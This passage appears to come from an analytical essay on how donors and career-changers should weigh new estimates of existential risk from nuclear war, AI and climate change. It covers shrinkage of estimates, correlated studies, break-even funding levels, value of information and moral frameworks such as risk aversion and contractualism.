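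The result depended heavily on the chance that the lobbying would succeed. An estimate based on past arms treaties was 17%, while multiplying the chances of persuading each of the three countries gave about 1 in 50 million. CEARCH gave most of the weight to the lower figure, but its ordinary weighted average was still 1.5%. One reader objected that numbers this far apart should be combined with a geometric mean. With the same weights, that gives about 1 in 10 million, which is lower by a factor of more than 100,000 and makes the lobbying only about 3% as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities.

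CEARCH later stopped work on the idea. A staff member said the organisation had worried about tractability, and suspected that the estimate would fall, perhaps by a couple of orders of magnitude. A hundredfold cut would leave the lobbying about 50 times as good as GiveWell's charities. Shrinkage could easily cut the original estimate further. If a donor expects a new cause to be about as good as GiveWell's charities, give or take one order of magnitude, and a one-week estimate has an error of two orders of magnitude, the central estimate falls to only 5.5 times as good.

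Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, doubts that shrinkage, the remedy Smith and Winkler recommended, works in practice. It can work well for an organisation that has made many estimates and measured the results, but nobody has such a record for preventing extinction. The analyst describes guessing the chance that someone will develop a working computer copy of a human brain, first as 1 in 10,000, then as 1 in 100, and settling on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. Treating that number like the odds of a coin toss would give a false sense of precision. The analyst prefers to look at a problem through several different models and to fund work whose results people can observe.

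This is a fair criticism of anyone who reports a shrunken estimate to two decimal places. Donors cannot learn from data whether a study of human extinction is wrong by one order of magnitude or two. But every reader gives the study some weight, even if that weight is zero, and the formula makes the weight explicit. Donors can run the formula with several plausible error sizes. If 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 40,000 would lead to the same donation, they don't need to know which is right.

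### Predictions about the distant future

A study's predictions usually become less accurate the further ahead they reach. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* used randomised trials of development programmes to compare predicted effects with actual effects, between one and 20 years ahead. The error grew gradually and roughly linearly over time.

Rethink Priorities then extended that line far into the future, using a prior with an expected effect of zero. According to its summary, a predicted effect should be reduced to 10% of its original size after 561 years and 1% after 6,168 years. Its introduction instead gives 1,600 and 18,000 years. Both pairs of figures fit a variance that grows in proportion to time. If the variance does grow that way, an effect predicted for 100 years from now should keep 38% of its size on the shorter figures and 64% on the longer ones.

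Shrinking each year's predicted benefit in this way could greatly reduce the weight given to future generations. If an action had the same predicted benefit in each of the 100 million years in 80,000 Hours' simple calculation, the shrunken total would equal only about 900 to 2,400 years of benefit at face value.

There are good reasons not to apply that discount directly to extinction. Rethink Priorities stresses that its results are highly uncertain and sensitive to modelling choices, and 20 years of data are weak evidence about the next thousand. The effects of a cash transfer may also fade or grow in ways that are hard to predict, whereas extinction is permanent. The remaining uncertainty is about how long humanity would otherwise have survived and how good its future would have been. The discount is better suited to claims that an action today will improve the values or institutions of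 a distant society.

### Six papers from one group

The shrinkage formula can combine several studies, but its simple form assumes their errors are independent. Papers from one research group often share data, software and assumptions, so a mistake in one may appear in all.

Suppose six papers each put a risk at 1 in 100,000, with an error of two orders of magnitude, and the donor starts with the same prior as before. If the errors are independent, the centre moves from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 16,000. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the six papers' average is much larger:

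> variance of the average = error² × (0.8 + 0.2 ÷ 6)

The central estimate then moves only to about 1 in 2,900. One paper alone would have moved it to 1 in 2,500, so the other five add little. More papers of the same kind would not help much, because averaging cannot remove the error they share.

Robock or Toon co-wrote most of the nuclear winter papers on 80,000 Hours' list, so another paper from their group should change a donor's mind less than one by an independent team that models the fires differently. Similarly, a forecast by an expert who relies on Ord's book adds little to Ord's own estimate.

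The strength of the evidence matters as well as its independence. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* points out that one observation with a likelihood ratio of 4 is worth as much as two independent observations with a ratio of 2 each. And if every study measures the same step of a long argument, the other steps stay as uncertain as they were. For example, running ten more climate models would not reduce our uncertainty about how much of a modern city would burn.

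### A risk of 1 in 170 billion

In 2024, Grilo put the chance of nuclear war causing human extinction in a typical year between 2025 and 2050 at 5.93 × 10^-12, or about 1 in 170 billion. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 per century is about 1 in 100,000 per year, which is 1.7 million times as high, but it covers more than extinction.

Grilo combined a chain of three probabilities with a prior based on past wars.

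| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A state uses a nuclear weapon in war in a given year | 1.31% | A Metaculus forecast of 29% before 2050 |
| The world then produces too little food | 4.22% | A simulation |
| The food shortage then causes extinction | 1 in 1 million | The typical lifespan of a mammal species, a million years |
| **Product of these three** | **5.53 × 10^-10** | |
| Prior chance that a war causes extinction in a given year | 6.36 × 10^-14 | War deaths from 1816 to 2014 |
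| **Geometric mean of the product and the prior** | **5.93 × 10^-12** | |

For the food step, Grilo simulated a million possible wars. He took the number of explosions from Metaculus forecasts, which gave a 39% chance of more than 100 and an 11% chance of more than 1,000 once nuclear war had begun. On average, about 35% of the weapons hit cities, with a typical yield of 121 kilotons. He drew the soot per kiloton from a wide distribution fitted to both sides' results in the nuclear winter dispute, which differ by a factor of about 68. Above 84 million tonnes of soot, people could not get enough calories on average even if they shared food equally, ate the crops now fed to animals and wasted nothing at home.

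This part of the calculation is careful and doesn't assume that either side is right about the soot. The final result depends much more on the 1-in-a-million figure and the prior, which have far less evidence behind them.

To set the prior, Grilo fitted 111 types of distribution to the share of the world's population that died in war each year. Grilo (2024) repeated this in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* with data from 1400 to 2000. Fitting curves to past wars may be a good way to estimate the chance of another war as bad as the Second World War. But an extinction-level war would be 30 to 100 times larger, and there are no data on wars between those sizes.

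Grilo's earlier post *Can a war cause human extinction?* discusses another analyst's estimate of about 1% for an extinction-level war over 77 years. That is about 1 in 7,700 per year, two billion times Grilo's prior. Both analysts extrapolated from the history of war, so most of the difference comes from the shape of the curve each assumed for wars worse than any on record. ÓhÉigeartaigh argues in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would take events that are unprecedented or have been very improbable, which leaves any estimate deeply uncertain.

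### Two ways to take an average

To take the geometric mean of two numbers, Grilo multiplied them and took the square root, which is the same as averaging them in powers of ten. The ordinary, or arithmetic, mean is much higher:

> (5.53 × 10^-10 + 6.36 × 10^-14) ÷ 2 = 2.77 × 10^-10

That is about 47 times Grilo's result. The arithmetic mean is right for a donor who thinks each number has a 50% chance of being the true risk, because the overall chance of extinction is then half of one plus half of the other. The lower number, however small, can at most halve the higher one, whereas it can pull a geometric mean down without limit. For example, a prior of 10^-30 would have reduced Grilo's answer to about 2 × 10^-20.

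The geometric mean makes more sense if both numbers are noisy measurements of the same risk, with errors in powers of ten. But it gives only the median of the distribution, and a donor needs the average, which is higher.

### The objections and Grilo's replies

One commenter questioned the 1 in a million figure. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years in ordinary conditions, but Grilo needed the chance of extinction during a global famine. If the chance of extinction were 1 in a million both in an ordinary year and after a nuclear war, the war would add no risk. Grilo answered that humans are much safer than a typical mammal in ordinary times because they produce far more food than they need, and that only a severe shortage would make them as vulnerable as a random mammal species.

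That makes the figure less odd, but it isn't evidence for the figure. A species that lasts a million years has a 1 in a million chance of extinction per year, and a nuclear famine could last several years. Oman's guess of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 for a war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot is better support for Grilo's figure. Grilo thought the risk would be much lower at 84 million tonnes. That is reasonable, but 84 million is only the threshold, and some of the simulated wars produce much more soot.

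Another commenter thought the final answer of 1 in 170 billion was far too confident, because justifying it would require someone to be able to make 170 billion independent predictions of this kind and be wrong only once. Grilo replied that the same objection would apply to saying that a person has an astronomically low chance of naturally growing to be ten metres tall, which nobody considers overconfident.

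The commenter pointed out that we have measured billions of people but never observed a full-scale nuclear war. Unusually low results are also a reason to suspect the model. If a program meant to print random digits prints 200 zeros in a row, a bug is a far more likely explanation than chance, which would produce that result with probability 10^-200. Grilo answered that the 1 in a million estimate was already meant to cover unknown dangers and would otherwise have been many orders of magnitude lower. If the superforecasters are right, the calculation misses 99.9998% of the risk.

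The estimate could easily be off by that much. When a model puts a risk this close to zero, nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Grilo also argued that unknown factors could make the estimate too high. But the true risk can be at most 5.93 × 10^-12 below the estimate, while it could be millions of times that amount above it.

A comment on *Can a war cause human extinction?* raised the related problem that a prior as low as 6.36 × 10^-14 takes very strong evidence to move. Increasing it to 1 in a million, for example, would take a likelihood ratio of about 16 million. The commenter, writing while a nuclear-armed state was at war in Ukraine, found this unreasonable.

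### What a 1% doubt does to the answer

Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 0.01% chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2050, or 3.57 × 10^-6 per year. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that Grilo is right and gives the superforecasters only a 1% chance:

> 99% × 5.93 × 10^-12 + 1% × 3.57 × 10^-6 ≈ 3.57 × 10^-8

The result is about 6,000 times Grilo's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the 1%. The table compares this with other changes to the calculation.

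| Version | Annual risk | Multiple of Grilo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grilo's estimate | 5.93 × 10^-12 | 1 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2.77 × 10^-10 | 47 |
| Arithmetic mean, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a food shortage causes extinction | 2.8 × 10^-8 | 4,700 |
| 1% chance that the superforecasters are right | 3.57 × 10^-8 | 6,000 |
| Superforecasters' estimate | 3.57 × 10^-6 | 600,000 |
| Grilo's estimate for AI | 1 × 10^-5 | 1.7 million |

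The critics are therefore right that the published number is much too low to use as a betting probability, but correcting it doesn't change Grilo's ranking. With the 1% doubt included, the estimated risk from nuclear war is still about 280 times smaller than Grilo's estimate for AI. Even the superforecasters' full estimate for nuclear war is almost three times smaller than that AI estimate.

The AI figure is no better supported than the nuclear one. Grilo started from the same mammal lifespan, which gives 1 in a million per year, and multiplied it by ten based on judgement. The tournament is better evidence than Grilo's figures for ranking AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction. None of these figures settles the dispute with Shulman over indirect risk.

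A donor who started with Ord's 1 in 1,000 per century can treat Grilo's post as one more study. The post puts the risk at 1 in 170 billion per year, about six orders of magnitude lower. If the donor's prior has an error of one order of magnitude and the post has an error of three, the central estimate moves to about 1 in 4,200 per century. If the post's error is only two, it moves to about 1 in 18,000. Either change is substantial, but both estimates remain far above the post's.

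### A checklist for reading a new study

1. Check what the number measures. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, a yearly risk is much smaller than a risk per century, and many studies leave out indirect effects.
2. Write down your own estimate, and how wrong it could be, before you look at the result.
3. Work out the study's error from its weakest steps. If four multiplied guesses each have an independent error of half an order of magnitude, the product has an error of one.
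4. Find out whether the researchers have already adjusted the result towards their own prior. If so, don't apply the same scepticism again.
5. Count independent teams and methods rather than papers.
6. Ask why you are reading about this study and not another. If someone picked it because its result was extreme, shrink it further.
7. If the result is very small, give a rival estimate a 1% chance of being right and recalculate.
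8. Compare the gap between the study and your estimate with their combined error, which is the square root of the two errors squared and added together. If the gap is more than about three times as large, at least one of the errors is probably too small, so correct that before you use the formula.

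## When should a new estimate change where money and careers go?

Suppose a donor puts the existential risk from AI at 10% and from nuclear war at 0.01%. The donor then reads a new study of nuclear famine, allows for its possible errors, and raises the nuclear figure tenfold, to 0.1%. Few studies justify such a large revision, and even after it the donor's estimate for AI is a hundred times higher. A donor who wants the single best use for $1,000 should therefore switch to nuclear work only if tractability and neglectedness together favour it by more than a hundredfold.

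Someone in charge of a whole portfolio should respond by moving a small share of the money. If returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar in a field is proportional to scale × tractability ÷ spending. The best split makes the next dollar equally valuable in every field, so each field should get money in proportion to its scale × tractability. With equal tractability, nuclear work should get 0.01 ÷ 10.01 of the total, or 0.1%, before the study and 0.1 ÷ 10.1, or 1%, after it. In a $1 billion portfolio, nuclear grants would rise from about $1 million to about $10 million, and AI grants would fall by less than 1%.

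This split assumes that one funder pays for everything. Real donors can only add to what others already spend, so they need to know how much that is.

### Current spending on the three risks

AI safety is much less neglected than it was two years ago. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose giving adds up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give through each other. The total also leaves out what AI companies spend on making their own models safe.

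Nuclear risk gets far less from donors. *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, by the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, puts philanthropic funding at about $45 million a year worldwide, with less than half going to the work most relevant to a catastrophe. Governments spend much more on reducing nuclear risk, about $10 billion a year by 80,000 Hours' guess, but mostly on stopping terrorists and additional countries from getting weapons. 80,000 Hours treats the $10 billion as equivalent to about $1 billion spent on preventing a large nuclear war.

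Climate change gets far more money than nuclear war or AI risk. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7–18.4 billion in 2024 to limit warming. Climate Policy Initiative (2026) puts all climate finance, including private investment in things like solar farms and electric cars, at about $2.1 trillion in 2025.

| Risk | Philanthropy per year | Wider spending per year |
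|---|---|---|
| AI | $1.85 billion (2026, expected) | No reliable total |
| Nuclear war | $45 million | About $1 billion, adjusted for relevance |
| Climate change | $11.7–18.4 billion (2024) | $2.1 trillion (2025, estimated) |

### Break-even risks

A donor can use these figures to calculate how high the nuclear risk would have to be before the next dollar did as much good there as in AI safety:

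> break-even nuclear risk = AI risk × (nuclear spending ÷ AI spending) × (AI tractability ÷ nuclear tractability)

If AI risk is 10%, tractability is equal and only philanthropy is counted, the break-even is 10% × 45 ÷ 1,850, or about 0.24%. The donor's original figure of 0.01% would have to rise 24-fold to reach it, so a tenfold rise isn't enough. If the $1 billion of government work is also counted, the break-even is about 5.4%, or 540 times the donor's figure.

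The table applies the same method to some of the best-known estimates. The figures from the 2022 tournament cover only extinction.

| Estimates | AI risk | Nuclear risk | Better use of the next dollar, counting only philanthropy | Better use, counting government nuclear work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord for AI, 80,000 Hours for nuclear war | 10% | 0.01% | AI, by 24 times | AI, by 540 times |
| Ord for both | 10% | 0.1% | AI, by 2.4 times | AI, by 54 times |
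| Tournament experts | 3% | 0.55% | Nuclear war, by 7.5 times | AI, by 3 times |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | Nuclear war, by 8 times | AI, by 3 times |

Experts' and superforecasters' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of eight, but both lead to the same donation. Changing which nuclear spending is counted can reverse that choice for both groups. A donor using either group's figures would therefore learn more from examining what governments do about nuclear risk than from deciding which group to trust.

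Government money should count to the extent that it pays for work that philanthropists would otherwise fund. A government programme to secure uranium in a third country barely reduces the usefulness of a crisis hotline between Washington and Beijing. But diplomats and arms inspectors on government salaries do some of the same work as charities. If only philanthropy counts, the MacArthur Foundation's exit raised the value of the next dollar spent on nuclear risk by up to 80%. If the field also includes $1 billion of relevant government work, losing even $25 million of grants would raise that value by only about 2.5%.

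For climate change, the gap is too large for this choice to matter. Even if only philanthropy counts, the break-even existential risk from climate change is between 63% and 99% for a donor who puts AI risk at 10%. For a donor who puts AI risk at 1%, it is still 6–10%, at least 60 times Ord's estimate for climate change. No plausible study of warming would close that gap on its own. These figures are averages over a whole field, so a donor might still find a neglected niche, such as research on whether societies would collapse at 4°C. The donor would then need to compare the money in that niche with the part of the risk that work there could reduce.

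Break-even points also change when funding changes, even if nobody has learned anything new about the dangers. With the 2025 total for AI safety funding, the nuclear break-even would have been 0.8% instead of 0.24%. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) suggests that a much larger increase in the field's funding may be coming. If AI safety funding grew another tenfold and nuclear funding stayed the same, the break-even would fall to 0.024%, only 2.4 times 80,000 Hours' estimate of the nuclear risk. Donors who follow only the research on AI risk could easily miss a more important change in the field's funding.

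### Why tractability is the weakest input

All of these results assume that doubling the spending on each risk would reduce it by the same proportion, but there is little evidence for that. Funders can add up their grants and forecasters can give a probability, but nobody has measured how much a grant lowered the chance of a nuclear war or an AI takeover.

80,000 Hours' rough figures for the share of a problem that doubling effort would solve range from 1% to 100%. That hundredfold range is wide enough to cancel AI's 24-fold lead in the first row of the table. For example, the next dollar would be equally valuable in both fields if doubling nuclear philanthropy removed 24% of the nuclear risk and doubling AI safety funding removed 1% of the AI risk. A 24% reduction in nuclear risk for another $45 million sounds optimistic, but the 1% reduction in AI risk for another $1.85 billion is also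 a guess.

Some evidence suggests that nuclear groups could use more money. Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that a group of funders received nearly 500 applications and funded 12 projects for $5.44 million. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the promising proposals totalled more than $68 million. The unfunded ones would have cost more than all donors now give to nuclear work in a year. Extra money could therefore be spent on existing proposals, but the funders' rating of "promising" doesn't measure how much risk those projects would remove.

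Longview Philanthropy also points to past successes. Donors paid for the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and helped shape treaties in 1963 and 1972. Donors also supported the early development of the Nunn–Lugar programme, which later dismantled much of the former Soviet arsenal. These are impressive cases, but people remember the conferences that led to treaties better than those that did not. The gains can also be lost, as when New START expired without a successor.

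Some work may even do harm. 80,000 Hours warns of this risk in nuclear policy, where a missile defence system might protect a country or tempt its rival to strike first. Readers of a Rethink Priorities essay disagreed about whether concern for AI safety had done harm. One thought it had inspired companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which then sped up the development of dangerous systems. Another replied that such companies would have appeared anyway.

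Evidence about whether a project helps or harms can matter more than a better estimate of the risk. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering a risk and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is 20% of what it would be if it were certain to help. Evidence that raised the 60% to 80% would triple the expected benefit, as would learning that the risk was three times as large.

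### When more research is worth paying for

McCaslin and colleagues scored questions by how much the answers would change a forecast. A donor should instead care about how much an answer would improve their decision.

Suppose grant A is certain to do 10 units of good. Grant B has a 90% chance of doing 1 unit and a 10% chance of doing 31, so its expected value is 4. A donor who has to choose now should pick A. If the donor could first find out what B is worth, they would still pick A nine times out of ten, but would switch to B when it was worth 31:

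> 90% × 10 + 10% × 31 = 12.1

The information raises the expected result from 10 to 12.1, so it is worth 2.1 units. If B could never be worth more than 9, no finding about B would change the choice, and the information would be worth nothing to this donor, even if a study moved the estimate for B from 1 to 9.

Real studies are sometimes wrong, and their value falls quickly as they become less reliable. The table assumes that a study reports that B is worth either 1 or 31, and is equally likely to be right in both cases.

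| Chance that the study is right | Value of the study |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 1.08 |
| 80% | 0.06 |
| 70% | 0 |

A study that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing here because even a favourable result would raise B's expected value to only 7.2, still less than 10. Two such studies together might be worth something if their errors were independent.

Suppose a donor's central guess for nuclear risk is 0.01%, with an error of one order of magnitude, and AI risk is fixed at 10%. The average across the possible values of nuclear risk, which should guide today's choice, is about 0.14%. This is below the break-even of 0.24%, so the donor should give to AI safety. But there is about an 8% chance that the true nuclear risk is above the break-even, so reliable research could change the choice. If government spending counts, the break-even is 5.4% and that chance is only about 0.3%,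 so the donor has much less reason to wait for better evidence.

Whether to pay for more research also depends on the size of the budget. In the example with grants A and B, a funder could spend up to 17% of its money on learning B's value for certain and still do as well as if it had chosen A immediately. For a funder with $100 million, that is $17 million, enough to pay for burn tests and surveys of buildings in several cities. For someone giving $1,000, it is about $170, which might cover an afternoon of reading. It makes sense for large funders to pay for this research and for small donors to use the results.

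### Large funders, small donors and specialists

Suppose a new study convinces everyone that the existential risk from nuclear war is 0.5%, about twice the break-even level if only philanthropic spending is counted. A large AI funder shouldn't move its whole budget to nuclear risk, because each dollar it moves makes the next one less valuable. After about $45 million, another dollar would do as much good in either field. Moving that much would double nuclear philanthropy but cut AI safety funding by only about 2.4%.

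A small donor's gift is too small to affect the value of the next dollar, so the whole gift should go wherever that value is highest. A revised estimate should redirect the gift only if it crosses the break-even, and then it should redirect all of it. The donor should still check what large funders have done since the study came out, because the advantage has gone if one of them has already moved $45 million.

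Career comparisons should use the number of people working on each risk rather than the dollars spent on it. About 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. For nuclear risk, 80,000 Hours counts about 70 staff at three of the largest non-profits and about 30 people in the effective altruism community, or roughly 100 in total. If AI risk is 10% and a person is equally suited to both fields, nuclear risk would have to be at least 1% for that person to do as much good by joining the nuclear field. Including the 20,000 or so people whom governments might employ on nuclear risk would raise that threshold above 100%.

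Few people are equally suited to nuclear policy and AI work. Suppose an arms-control negotiator would achieve 30 times as much in nuclear policy as in a junior AI job. On the narrower count of 100 people, AI leads by a factor of 10 if the nuclear risk is 0.1%, so the negotiator should stay. If the risk is 0.01%, AI leads by a factor of 100, and the negotiator should consider leaving. This tenfold revision wouldn't affect a new graduate with no relevant experience, who should choose AI in either case. A specialist can therefore have more reason than a donor to follow the research closely.

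Changing careers also takes time. If retraining takes three years, someone with 20 working years left needs the new job to be only about 18% more valuable per year to make up for the lost time. Someone with five years left needs it to be two and a half times as valuable. Because a career change is hard to reverse, people should be slower to change jobs than donations in response to one paper.

Some specialists can change their focus without giving up their skills. Longview Philanthropy funds research on how AI-assisted targeting and new missile defences affect deterrence. This research needs people who already understand nuclear strategy. Governments also need younger nuclear specialists. According to 80,000 Hours, about 40% of the staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American arsenal, are eligible to retire.

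### Counting only people alive today

The calculations so far have compared existential risks, which matter most to people who give great weight to future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations count for nothing. They use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

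They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than a tenth of humanity. Using Ord's estimates, they put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

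Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures that includes better protective equipment, taking American missiles off high alert and research on AI alignment. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They value the benefit to Americans in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the measures lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
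2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost on these deliberately cautious assumptions. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive, which makes the measures worth $517 billion to them alone. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which raises the ratio to over 5. Also using the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3% raises it to over 20.

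The result depends most on the size of the cut in risk. The 0.1-point estimate rests on the claim that, across thousands of imagined worlds that all fit our present evidence, the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. That claim appeals to plausibility rather than evidence. But on the cautious figures, the measures would still pay for themselves if they cut the risk by 0.062 points, or about a thirtieth of the 1.85%. Even if AI posed no danger, they would need to remove only about 8% of the risk from nuclear war and pandemics to pay for themselves. A government could therefore accept a much lower estimate of AI risk without abandoning the whole programme, though it might spend less on AI.

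The analysis is less useful for ranking nuclear war against AI because it combines the measures into one package. Most of the itemised cost is for pandemics, while nuclear war and AI each get up to $10 billion. On the cautious figures, $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That reduction is about 0.3% of the nuclear risk over the decade, or 0.15% of the AI risk. Shulman and Thornley admit that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would achieve.

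Shulman and Thornley's probabilities still show how much the ranking depends on ethics. AI is 1,000 times as dangerous as nuclear war for a longtermist who uses the figures at the start of this section, but only twice as dangerous for someone who uses Shulman and Thornley's figures and cares only about people alive today. On the second view, if the two problems are equally tractable and only philanthropy counts, the next dollar would do about 20 times as much good in nuclear work as in AI safety. If the $1 billion of government work counts too, it would do almost the same amount of good in either.

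A study of soot or famine could easily change this second ranking. The 5% assumes that every full-scale nuclear war would kill at least five billion people, which would be far too many if Los Alamos is right about the smoke. Shulman and Thornley themselves put the chance of a full-scale war nearer 3%. The nuclear winter dispute should therefore matter more to someone focused on people alive today than to a longtermist who expects humanity to survive either way.

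Climate change still ranks below nuclear war even on this measure. A million heat deaths a year would total 100 million over a century, compared with an expected 250 million from a 5% chance of losing five billion people. Climate philanthropy is already more than ten times the $1 billion that governments spend on relevant nuclear work, so to match a nuclear dollar, a climate dollar would have to be about 30 to 46 times as effective at reducing its share of the problem. This comparison leaves out other harms from warming, and climate projects may well be more tractable, since people can see whether emissions fall.

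Shulman and Thornley also think that a purely longtermist argument would demand too much of governments. If losing future generations is overwhelmingly bad, almost any sacrifice today is justified if it slightly reduces the chance of that loss. A government might have to cut pensions and medical care to build self-sufficient underground colonies, and voters would remove it from office. They recommend that longtermists campaign for policies that pass a cost-benefit test, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much as purely longtermist policies would. Longtermists could then try to persuade the public to pay for extras, such as refuges to help civilisation recover.

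### Risk aversion and contractualism

Under expected value, saving one life for certain is as good as a one in a million chance of saving a million lives. Many people find this hard to accept. Rethink Priorities examined alternatives to expected value in a series of reports called the CURVE sequence, which compares work on existential risk with global health and animal welfare. The reports don't rank AI, nuclear war and climate change against each other, but their methods can be used to do so.

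It distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion:

- **Aversion to bad outcomes** gives extra weight to the worst things that could happen to the world.
- **Aversion to making no difference** gives less weight to actions that will probably achieve nothing or could do harm.
- **Aversion to ambiguity** gives less weight to actions whose chances of success are themselves very uncertain.

One way to model aversion to bad outcomes is to square the probability of the better outcome. If the world has a 90% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe, that chance gets a weight of 81%. Lowering the total risk by one percentage point raises the weight to 82.8%, so the reduction counts for 1.8 points instead of 1. This strengthens the case for preventing catastrophes in general, but it doesn't change the order of AI risk and nuclear risk if the two catastrophes are equally bad, because a percentage point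 removed from either counts the same.

Aversion to making no difference can have the opposite effect. Suppose one project is sure to save 10 lives, while another has a one in a million chance of saving eight billion. The second saves 8,000 lives on average. But if a donor expresses this aversion by squaring the chance of success before multiplying by the lives saved, the second project scores only 0.008 and the first still scores 10. Such a donor would probably choose proven health programmes over work on any of the three risks. Among the three, they would favour projects that are useful even if no catastrophe was ever going to happen, such as a clean energy technology that also reduces air pollution.

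Aversion to ambiguity counts against prioritising AI risk in particular, because estimates of that risk vary widely and rest heavily on judgement. Evidence that narrows the range of estimates usually lowers the average, which gives a donor who follows expected value less reason to give. The same evidence may make a donor who dislikes ambiguity more willing to give, because the odds are clearer.

Rethink Priorities also considers contractualism, the view that an action is right if we can justify it to each person it affects. On this view, adding up small benefits to billions of people does little to justify an action, because each person has only a weak claim. Rethink Priorities argues that contractualism favours the most reliable global health work over preventing existential catastrophes, even if prevention has a higher expected value. A contractualist would therefore have little reason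 to change a donation if the estimated chance of nuclear extinction rose from 0.01% to 0.1%.

Expected value doesn't automatically favour preventing extinction. When Rethink Priorities counted only the next few generations, it found that such work was probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health programmes. A far larger advantage depends on several assumptions about the distant future. One common assumption is that humanity is passing through a short period of high risk, after which well-designed AI will make the world safe. Rethink Priorities identified at least 18 premises that this assumption may depend on. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each was 90% likely, the chance that all were true would be 15%. At 80% each, it would be about 2%.

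Estimates also depend on an assumption about how long the benefits of prevention last. Rethink Priorities thinks few actions lower the risk for more than 50 years. If a nuclear treaty lowered the yearly risk for 10 years and a method of aligning AI lowered it by the same amount for 50, the AI work would be worth five times as much. New evidence about how long treaties last could therefore matter as much as a new warhead count.

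To help donors combine such assumptions, Rethink Priorities built a cross-cause model that compares work such as cash transfers, animal welfare campaigns and efforts to reduce risks from nuclear war or AI. Users can keep the default inputs or enter their own ranges, and the model shows the range of results. Rethink Priorities doesn't present it as a way to settle how money should be divided. It found that the value of preventing catastrophes depends heavily on future population growth, and that a few rare combinations of extreme inputs may determine the average. If one of a thousand simulated futures were worth a million units and the rest were worth one unit each, that one future would account for almost all of the average. A study that ruled it out would change the result far more than a study that doubled the estimated value of all the others.

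*Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a reply subtitled "The Good and the Gaps", accepts that preventing extinction may be overwhelmingly valuable only in a few unlikely futures. But its author prefers expected value because the alternatives have strange results too. Contractualism can favour spending a billion dollars to save one person for certain over spending it to save far more people with near certainty. Risk aversion can lead to plainly bad choices, and it doesn't always stop tiny chances of huge rewards from dominating the decision.

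The reply's best objection is that the series looks mainly at extinction. Preventing extinction this year doesn't stop it from happening later, so the benefit may be short-lived. Some other outcomes could last much longer. If the first very powerful AI systems lock in their builders' values, influencing those values once could have permanent effects. This would favour work on who controls AI over work that only prevents a war for a decade. This argument is speculative, as the reply admits, and better values would still be lost if humanity later died out.

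### Dividing a budget among moral outlooks

Most people aren't certain which of these outlooks is right. The method favoured in the reply, maximising expected choiceworthiness, treats moral theories like uncertain facts. A donor gives each theory a probability, works out how good each action would be if the theory were true, and averages the results, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a donor has 10% confidence in longtermism, which values an AI grant at a million units, and 90% confidence in a view that gives the AI grant no value but values a malaria grant at 100. The AI grant scores 100,000, while the malaria grant scores little more than 90, assuming longtermism gives it little value. The AI grant scores higher because longtermism assigns it such a large value, even though the donor thinks longtermism is probably false. The method also assumes that both theories measure value in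 the same units, which is hard to justify.

A donor can avoid this by dividing the budget among the outlooks in proportion to their confidence in each, then spending each part as they would if that outlook were correct. Suppose a donor splits $100 million as follows, with nuclear war and AI sharing the first two parts in proportion to their scale. The first row uses a nuclear risk of 0.01%, and the second uses Shulman and Thornley's figures.

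| Outlook | Budget | Nuclear share | Nuclear grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermism | $50 million | 0.1% | $50,000 |
| People alive today | $30 million | 33% | $10 million |
| The most certain help | $20 million | 0% | $0 |

A study that raised the estimated chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war tenfold would add about $450,000 to the longtermist part's nuclear grants. A famine study that halved the estimated number of deaths from nuclear war, but left the estimated existential risk unchanged, would cut the nuclear share of the second part from 33% to 20% and move $4 million to AI. That is about nine times as much money, although the estimate changed by a factor of two rather than ten. The famine study would move no money if the whole budget were longtermist.

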